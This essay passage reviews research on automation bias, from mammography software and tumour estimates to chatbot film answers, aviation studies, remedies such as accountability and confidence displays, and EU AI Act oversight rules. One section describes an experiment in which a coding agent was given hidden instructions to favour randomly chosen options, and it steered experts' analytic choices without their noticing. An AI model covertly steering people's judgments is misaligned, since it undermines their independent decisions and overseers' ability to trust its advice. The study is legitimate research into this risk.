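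Software can also give a verdict on the whole image. In *The message matters* (2024), participants searched mammograms with the help of such verdicts. They missed more cancers when the software gave no verdict or advised against a recall, and raised more false alarms when it advised one. Both effects were stronger when every image came with a verdict than when only some did. In related experiments, reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants missed fewer cancers overall if they searched the image before seeing any of the software's marks.

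Practising radiologists adjust for an aid's weaknesses to some extent. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), radiologists estimated how likely cancer was, given the software's finding and its false alarm rate. They took the false alarm rate into account when the software found cancer, but ignored it when the software found none.

That is less of a mistake than it sounds. Suppose one woman in 100 has cancer and the software catches 90% of cancers. If its false alarm rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance of cancer after a positive finding drops from 8.3% to 4.3%, but the chance after a negative finding rises only slightly, from 0.11% to 0.13%. A radiologist judging a negative finding therefore mainly needs to know what share of cancers the software misses.

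Expertise did not always protect readers. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a comparison of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. This makes sense if the software was worse than they were at finding such cancers, because relying on it would then hurt them more than it would hurt less skilled readers. But six readers is a very small sample, and if the researchers selected them by their unaided scores, some of the decline would be due to good luck in those scores that didn't repeat.

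### Seven per cent of what?

Pathologists have a similar problem to mammogram readers, but they often have to give a number instead of a yes or no. Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%. With fewer, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

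Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Most had more than 15 years of experience. All participants estimated the percentage in 20 images, then did so again for the same images two weeks later with an AI model's predictions on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

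The researchers had trained a real model on one collection of breast cancer images and then used it on other collections as well, including images of bowel cancer. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

The experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 under it. But in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% mark two weeks earlier moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one when the AI was correct.

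So experts who switched sides to match the AI lost slightly more correct answers than they gained, even though the average estimate had moved closer to the truth. This can happen because most improvements in an estimate don't move it across the threshold. Moving from 70% to 60% when the truth is 58% reduces the average error but doesn't change the decision about the test.

Rosbach and colleagues call the 7% an automation bias rate and note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all the AI-aided estimates, even though an expert could make this error only when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right before. If the AI was on the wrong side for 5 of the 20 images, for example, the 28 experts would have had at most 140 chances to make the error, and 38 errors would be a rate of at least 27%.

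Also, the AI probably did not cause all 38 errors. Nobody made a second round of estimates without it, and experts who find the task this hard may well give a different number two weeks later for no particular reason. An estimate that starts on the right side can only switch to the wrong one, so some of the 38 errors would probably have happened anyway. Chance would explain some of the 29 improvements too.

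Even when the AI did cause errors, the experts may not have let it replace their own judgement. On average, their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%. If the truth was 18%, this counts as a correct judgement overturned, even though the expert gave more weight to their own estimate than to the AI's.

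Averaging two estimates makes sense when they are independent and about equally good. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is less than they should. These experts moved further, which is closer to the ideal when the adviser is good. But they also moved towards the AI when its predictions were poor, giving those predictions less weight without ignoring them.

Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 overturned judgements both with and without the time limit, but those made under pressure were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 for the others. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt surer of their AI-aided answers relied on it more, although the experiment cannot show whether confidence led to reliance or the reverse.

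### Wrong answers about films

A pathologist has the image to look at, but people who ask a chatbot a question often have only its answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how such an answer affects people who could admit that they don't know.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers had chosen details that people seldom write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would have to guess. In all but the first experiment, people who wanted advice received one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier.

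The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer. Where money was at stake, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI answered live, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored wrong answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
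| 2: people also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the money at each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared without a request | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the conditions without money, people with access to AI gave more answers but got only 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

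If people had used the advice only when they had no idea of the answer, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Instead, roughly 18 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong, so people must have dropped correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. These mistakes resemble commission errors, with the person's own memory as the contradictory information.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the second experiment, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4 when it was not, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. With 17% right, 2% declined and 81% wrong, they would still have lost an average of 6.4 cents per question under the payment rule. People without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, so both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all six.

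Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the advice to be wrong so that the results could not be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know it was wrong. They brought their experience of other AI systems, and when the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models often got most of them right. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is better than declining whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right three times in four should therefore follow it and almost never decline, and an average confidence of 76 would be about right.

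The experiments therefore measure how strongly an AI's answer influences people. To find out whether people rely on AI too much, researchers would have to give them advice of known reliability, let them learn how good it is, and compare their choices with an ideal user's. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct.

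They also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern. But this design has the same difficulty, since people can't adjust to a change in reliability they have no way of noticing.

The result also seems to conflict with the experiments on coloured dots, in which people gave a good aid too little weight. The most likely reason is that those people could see the dots and form their own impression, while most people in the film experiments had little basis for judging the advice. If so, both groups relied on their own impressions as far as they could and used the aid for the rest.

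### Judgement calls with no right answer

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment with professional users and a much more capable system. Its announcement, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, begins with a common assumption about AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, which is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In the underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts really make those decisions.

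Fifty analysts who specialise in cause and effect worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for its farms, and the analysts had to estimate whether it raised productivity and recommend whether to extend or end it. On the way they faced four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

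- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences between farms or to compare changes over time
- whether to assess all of the cooperative's farms or only the enrolled ones
- whether to count every farm equally or by how much it produces

For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. A separate toss decided which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers gave the agent its preferences in hidden instructions, which also told it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

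The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but the agent did not sway all of those choices, because the coin would have matched their own preference half the time anyway. If each choice either followed the agent or ignored it, then 72% followed it and half of the remaining 28% agreed with it by chance. The trial's main estimate is also 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

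The agent's preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. Its preferences on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore judge the final result independently and still reach the conclusion made likely by the agent's four earlier preferences, which were set by coin toss.

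According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The 82% also comes from an analysis that was not in the plan. Neither problem matters much for an effect as large as 72 points. Another limitation is that the agent argued for its side on every choice, which an ordinary assistant might not do.

It is harder to say whether the analysts did anything wrong. There was no right answer, so nobody made an omission or commission error. When two methods are equally defensible, accepting the one a competent colleague suggests saves time and does not harm the analysis. Using AI may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that analyses done without AI took a median of 90 minutes and 55% had serious flaws, compared with 65 minutes and 6% for those done with AI.

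The harm appears when many people follow the same model. In the trial, the agent's preferences varied at random, but a commercial model will tend to favour the same option for everyone. If 100 teams would split evenly between two methods on their own, but all use one model and follow it as often as these analysts did, 86 will choose the method it favours. Readers of their reports will see what looks like broad professional agreement but reflects one model's tendency. IT之家 says that the researchers warned of this false consensus, and of a similar loss of independence when people use AI to help review the safety of AI.

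### Did they know whose idea it was?

The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That is fair, but the analysts may have had an innocent reason for not mentioning the agent. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and a good reason for using a method doesn't depend on who suggested it. Few analysts would credit the textbook they learned a method from, either. Their answers don't show whether they found the agent's arguments convincing or went along with it and borrowed the arguments later.

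People overlooked such influences long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as students', even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted the influence, but most of the agents denied it.

### What still holds from the 1990s?

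The old explanations of automation bias fit some of the new evidence well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as the effort-saving explanation predicts. People who thought well of AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions, which fits the idea that people defer to a machine they regard as an authority.

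But the early experiments nearly always gave participants a reliable way to check the aid. Skitka's students had gauges that were never wrong, and the students in Berlin could open readings that showed whether the aid was right. A person who asks a chatbot about a film has to leave the conversation to check the answer. The analysts with the farm data could not have checked theirs this way at all, because no reading can show whether yield per hectare is the right thing to measure.

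Many mistakes that people accept from AI assistants may not count as automation bias, because people have no better information to contradict the advice. Some outputs do have a good check, such as code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works. Herdagdelen and colleagues argue that, as AI improves at tasks with checkable answers, judgement calls will make up more of an expert's work. Bainbridge complained that designers leave operators with the tasks that designers cannot automate. Similarly, experts who work with AI may be left with the decisions that are hardest to check.

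A second AI model can sometimes serve in place of a gauge as a check on the first. It would have helped with some of the film questions, since the three leading models often knew what Step 3.5 Flash did not. But all three failed on the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. If models learn from much the same text, they will tend to lack the same facts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the same problem when they compared two displays that both got their position from the GPS.

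### Advice that comes with reasons

An alarm from the 1990s was either on or off, whereas an AI assistant can explain its recommendation, answer objections and supply the wording for the user's report. In principle this should make errors easier to catch, because a person who doesn't know whether an answer is right may still spot a bad argument for it. It could also make errors harder to catch, if users feel that reading a plausible argument is the same as checking the answer.

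The trial with the analysts shows that people adopt an agent's arguments along with its advice. It doesn't show that the arguments caused them to follow the advice, because no group received the agent's preference without reasons. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that fluent answers make people feel sooner that they know enough. The model in their experiments was instructed to answer briefly. Its short replies about a hairstyle or a turtle were enough to make "I don't know" nearly disappear, so long explanations aren't necessary for the effect. The researchers could not rule out other causes, including trust in AI and the convenience of having something to write down.

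### An uneven record

Users of older aids could learn what the aid was good at, because it did one thing. If a fire warning system had been right 50 times, all 50 were evidence of how well it detected fires. AI assistants answer questions about almost anything, and Bengio and colleagues describe their abilities as "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture, so how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

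The film questions are a small example. The leading models often gave the right colour for a team's uniform but always got the type of a character's vehicle wrong. To a person, these are the same sort of detail, and a user could not have predicted from the question which one the models would get right. Users can check an aid more closely where it is weak only if they know where that is, and it may change with new versions of a model.

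Agents add a further complication because one request can involve many steps. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of single questions right, and a user who has learned this gives it a 50-step task in which any error would spoil the result. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The user's accurate belief about single answers would still lead them to check the finished work far too little. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes will do better, but the user needs to know how much better.

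It is hard for outsiders to establish how often people check an agent's work in ordinary use. AI companies hold most of the records, and Bengio and colleagues name limited access to such data as an obstacle to independent research. An hour-long experiment can't answer the question either, because the habit of skipping checks takes time to develop.

### When the model is better than the person checking it

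The rule for checking left out that a person whose only check is their own judgement can also reject correct work. This matters more as models become more capable than the people who review them.

Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer wrongly overrules a correct output, and *M* the harm that this does. As before, *r* is the system's reliability, *d* the chance of catching an error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it and *c* the cost of the review. Reviewing is then worthwhile on average only when

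(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *a* × *M*.

Suppose a model's analyses are sound 94% of the time, roughly the figure IT之家 reports for the analysts' work with AI, and a reviewer catches half of the flawed analyses but wrongly overrules 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 analyses, the reviewer stops 30 flawed ones and overrules 94 sound ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the review does more harm than good, even if it takes no time. To do more good than harm, this reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about 3.2% of the sound analyses. If the model's analyses were sound 99% of the time, the limit would be about 0.5%.

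The result changes if the model's errors are much more harmful than the reviewer's. If a missed flaw does ten times as much damage as a needless correction, the same reviewer is worth having when the model is 94% accurate, provided the review doesn't take too much time or money. At 99% accuracy, the needless corrections outweigh the benefit again. So people who approve an AI's work without changing anything may be careless, or they may have correctly concluded that they would only make it worse, and we can't tell which from the number of outputs they reject.

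The calculation also treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but relying on AI may weaken it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they started using it. In 1983, Bainbridge expected the same decline in plant operators. A reviewer who lost skill this way would catch fewer errors and wrongly reject more good work, while the model they review keeps getting better.

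## Can training, accountability or design prevent it?

Each explanation of automation bias implies a remedy. If people rely on an aid because it seems to share the responsibility, they should rely on it less when they have to answer for the result. If they think too highly of the aid, they need better information about when it fails. If they rely on it to save effort, making its advice easier to check should help. Researchers have tried all three, and the results are also evidence about the causes.

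### Making people answer for the result

*Accountability* means expecting to have to justify one's performance to someone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect on 181 people in an experiment published in 2000. People made fewer errors with an aid when they had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy, but not when they had to account for their speed.

This result fits both the responsibility explanation and the rule for checking. A student who overlooks a gauge on an imaginary aircraft loses nothing unless she has to justify the mistake afterwards, which makes more checks worthwhile. If she has to justify slow responses instead, fewer checks are worthwhile because each one takes time. The experiment therefore shows that accountability can work, but not that people had been leaving the responsibility to the aid.

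Professional pilots responded less to demands for accountability. In their 1998 simulator flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how far pilots had to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experiment required, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Airline pilots answer for their decisions throughout their careers, so an experiment may add little to the accountability they already feel. The link between feeling accountable and checking may also come from temperament, since a careful pilot is likely to do both. In that case, an airline could not get the same benefit by demanding more accountability.

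A lack of motivation may still explain some of the bias in experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence gave experts tasks that suited their work. But experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison can't separate motivation from knowledge. A lack of motivation also doesn't easily explain why nearly every airline pilot in the 1998 flights shut down an engine after a false warning.

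There is little other research to settle the question. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most work on accountability concerns how people deal with each other rather than with machines. The result about speed may be the most useful one for employers. A hospital that judges its doctors by how many patients they see per hour holds them accountable for something that discourages checking.

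### Would a second person help?

A second person can catch errors the first one misses, but each may also leave the work to the other. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone.

She and her colleagues tested whether having a partner would help people using an aid. They gave their flight task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

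The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people had watched independently and each had missed 31%, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time, so a pair would have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. The co-pilots evidently added very little, either because they left the watching to the pilot or because the arithmetic kept them busy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every co-pilot had arithmetic to do.

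Automation bias also persisted among 48 airline pilots in a companion experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. Skitka notes that these pilots flew only in pairs, so there were no solo pilots to compare them with.

### Telling people about automation bias

The student experiment also tested three kinds of instruction. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's advice against the gauges and map, and others that they *must*. A third group also had to check it, but learned about automation bias as well, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of all the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every piece of advice.

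| Instruction | Average commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the briefing on automation bias clearly reduced commission errors. Students who received it made about a third fewer than those who were merely free to check, but they still followed wrong advice 43% of the time. The "Verify" prompt had no effect. Nothing reduced omission errors, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated when they published the crew experiment in a journal. Neither briefings nor prompts reduced errors among the 48 airline pilots.

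A plausible reason the briefing helped with only one type of error is that wrong advice appears on the screen, and seeing it can remind a student to check the gauges. Students get no such reminder when the aid misses an event. To avoid omission errors, they would have had to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight, looking away from the joystick task much more often.

The prompt probably failed because it appeared with every piece of advice, right or wrong, so students could not use it to tell which advice to check. After seeing it many times beside correct advice, they had good reason to ignore it.

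A briefing may also make people reject good advice. Skitka counted errors only on events where the aid failed, so we don't know whether the briefed students did worse on the others. Even a few extra errors there could outweigh the benefit. In her earlier experiment, the aid handled 88 events correctly for every six on which it gave wrong advice. At that ratio, the briefing would prevent 1.25 commission errors. If it also made students respond wrongly or too late on two of the other 88 events, they would do better without it.

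### Letting people see the aid fail

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. In the first Berlin experiment, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but still not fully. In the later experiment with 88 students, those who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow the next one, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

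This is encouraging, but the benefit may not last. A trainee who has seen one failure may use the aid for months without noticing another, and learn to skip checks again. Training also has to show failures far more often than they occur at work. Someone who sees an aid fail in one training case out of five may conclude that it is 80% reliable when it is 99% reliable, and start to overrule correct advice.

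Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Such standards would be more useful if they tested whether people knew where a system fails. An officer on the *Royal Majesty* could have passed a test on how often GPS receivers lose their signal without knowing that the ship's receiver would keep sending positions to the autopilot after losing its own.

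### Showing how confident the aid is

Even a well-trained user can't tell from an aid's overall record whether it is right this time. Some aids can estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and designers can display this estimate.

Suppose an aid is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and reports either high or low confidence in each answer.

| Aid's confidence | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
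|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Low | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| **All cases** | **1,000** | **100** | **10%** |

Suppose also that a check always reveals an error, and that each check counts as a loss of 1 and each missed error as a loss of 5. A user who knows only the overall error rate should never check, because a check adds 1 to the loss and prevents an average of only 0.5. The 100 errors then produce a loss of 500. A user who sees the aid's confidence should check only the 200 uncertain answers. Those checks add 200 and the 16 remaining errors add 80, for a total loss of 280. The aid is equally accurate in both cases, but seeing its confidence lets the user check the answers most likely to be wrong.

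*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. Pilots with the updates stalled less often and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, which matters because the wrong response can make the situation worse.

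This supports the idea that misjudged reliability causes some of the errors. If the pilots had erred only because they deferred to the machine or wanted to save effort, showing them its confidence should have helped less. But in Bartlett's later experiments with coloured dots, people used an aid's advice inefficiently even when it came with a confidence rating. The pilots could respond to low confidence by watching how the aircraft behaved, while people judging dots had no further evidence to look for and could only give the advice less weight, which they found hard to do well.

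A confidence display can also cause new omission and commission errors if it is wrong. In the table, the user never checks the 800 answers that the aid marks as high-confidence, so all 16 errors among them get through. If a software update made the aid wrong more often without lowering the confidence it displays, the user would have no reason to start checking those answers.

### Making checks easier

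The rule for checking implies that easier checking should make a large difference. If designers cut the time and effort a check takes to a tenth, checking becomes worthwhile for an aid that fails a tenth as often.

Human factors researchers had generally thought that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once, but experiments in health care had found it among people with just one. In a 2017 systematic review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera suggested that the effort needed to verify a decision aid's output could explain the difference. Even a person with only one task may find the checking too demanding.

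Two earlier results fit this suggestion. Thackray and Touchstone's students could check their aid without looking away from their task, and the aid did them little harm. The medical students had to look medicines up in a reference, and they did much worse with faulty software than with none. The two tasks also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the effort of checking. The experiment with AI-suggested labels came closer to that, because it varied the effort of correcting a wrong label.

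Easier access to information can't solve the whole problem. In Berlin, some students opened every reading they needed but still didn't take in what it showed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that explaining an AI's answer can also fail to reduce overreliance, and can even increase it, because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

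### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer, using designs called *cognitive forcing functions*. Medicine and aviation have long used similar measures, such as checklists or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them consider why it might be wrong. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

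Ghosh and colleagues compared two such designs for reviewing longer pieces of AI work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising council meeting minutes. For each task, an AI system supplied a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, completed an exercise if their group had one, and then judged it again.

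One group had to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed about the task. A second group had to identify the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" exercise brought no further benefit and may have done harm, yet people thought this exercise was more helpful than the question. It may have worked less well because people can explain why a step matters without asking whether it belongs in the plan, whereas they have to compare the plan with the task to find an assumption. A company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

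This result is more encouraging than the failure of the "Verify" prompt, because users can ignore a word on a screen but have to do something to answer a question. The result also supports the effort-saving explanation, since people noticed more problems once they could no longer skip the thinking. But the participants knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, and most of the plans contained errors. At work, where errors are rarer, people might learn to click through the questions as quickly as possible.

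Compulsory thinking also becomes less efficient as AI improves, because it takes time whether or not there is an error. Suppose an exercise takes one minute per draft and reduces the share of wrong drafts that people accept from 60% to 40%. If one draft in 20 is wrong, preventing one error takes 100 minutes. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. That may be a good use of time for legal contracts but not for routine emails. Designers could save time by requiring the exercise only when the system is unsure or the stakes are high, but they would need a reliable way to identify those cases.

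### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include systems used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that develop these systems must supply them in a way that enables human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

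These rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety laws. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened a more general duty on staff training, so that companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

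The experiments give only modest support to the idea that making people aware of automation bias prevents it. A briefing on automation bias reduced commission errors among students, but not omission errors, and it did not help airline pilots. Instructions to check were even less effective. The medical students in the prescribing experiment and the Berlin students were both told to check, and many followed wrong advice anyway. A provider that added a paragraph about automation bias to its manual would be doing less than Skitka, whose students heard the explanation just before they started work.

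Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the duty as only a requirement to give notice. They argue that courts should expect measures that make the bias less likely, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least leaves out another party that should share it. A provider controls the display and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each overseer handles, how much training they get and what they are accountable for. The Act separately requires these organisations to choose competent overseers and support them, but that requirement doesn't mention automation bias.

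Providers could also overcorrect for automation bias. Article 14 names no other bias, not even *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried about fines might fill its display with warnings that the system may be wrong. Overseers would then reject correct output more often, which would harm the organisation and people such as loan applicants with a good case. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this risk because they preferred human errors to letting machines make the decisions.

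Some systems may be exempt from the duty. Under an exception in the Act, a provider can decide that a system is not high-risk because, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system even if its provider intended it only to support them. The exception therefore depends on the independent human judgement that automation bias undermines.

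Enforcement will be difficult for the same reason that complacency is hard to prove after an accident. A regulator can't see whether an overseer was aware of the bias, and a single wrong decision doesn't show that the overseer relied too much on the system. Sometimes nobody can say which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But an overseer might reasonably judge that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on that threshold.

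Where there is a right answer, testing overseers would be more informative than asking about their awareness. An organisation could plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many its overseers catch, along with how many correct outputs they reject. It would need to plant a fair number of errors to get a precise estimate. If an overseer misses 40% of errors, a test with 20 planted errors could easily show a miss rate between 20% and 60%, while 100 would narrow the range to about 30% to 50%. The test would also give overseers regular experience of failures, provided someone told them afterwards what they had missed. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will require anything so costly for every high-risk system.

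Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs, who shared one screen and one set of buttons, did no better than individuals. If two people each wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches and made their mistakes independently, both would confirm only 9%. The figure would probably be higher because they would see the same blurred photograph and the same suggested match. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.
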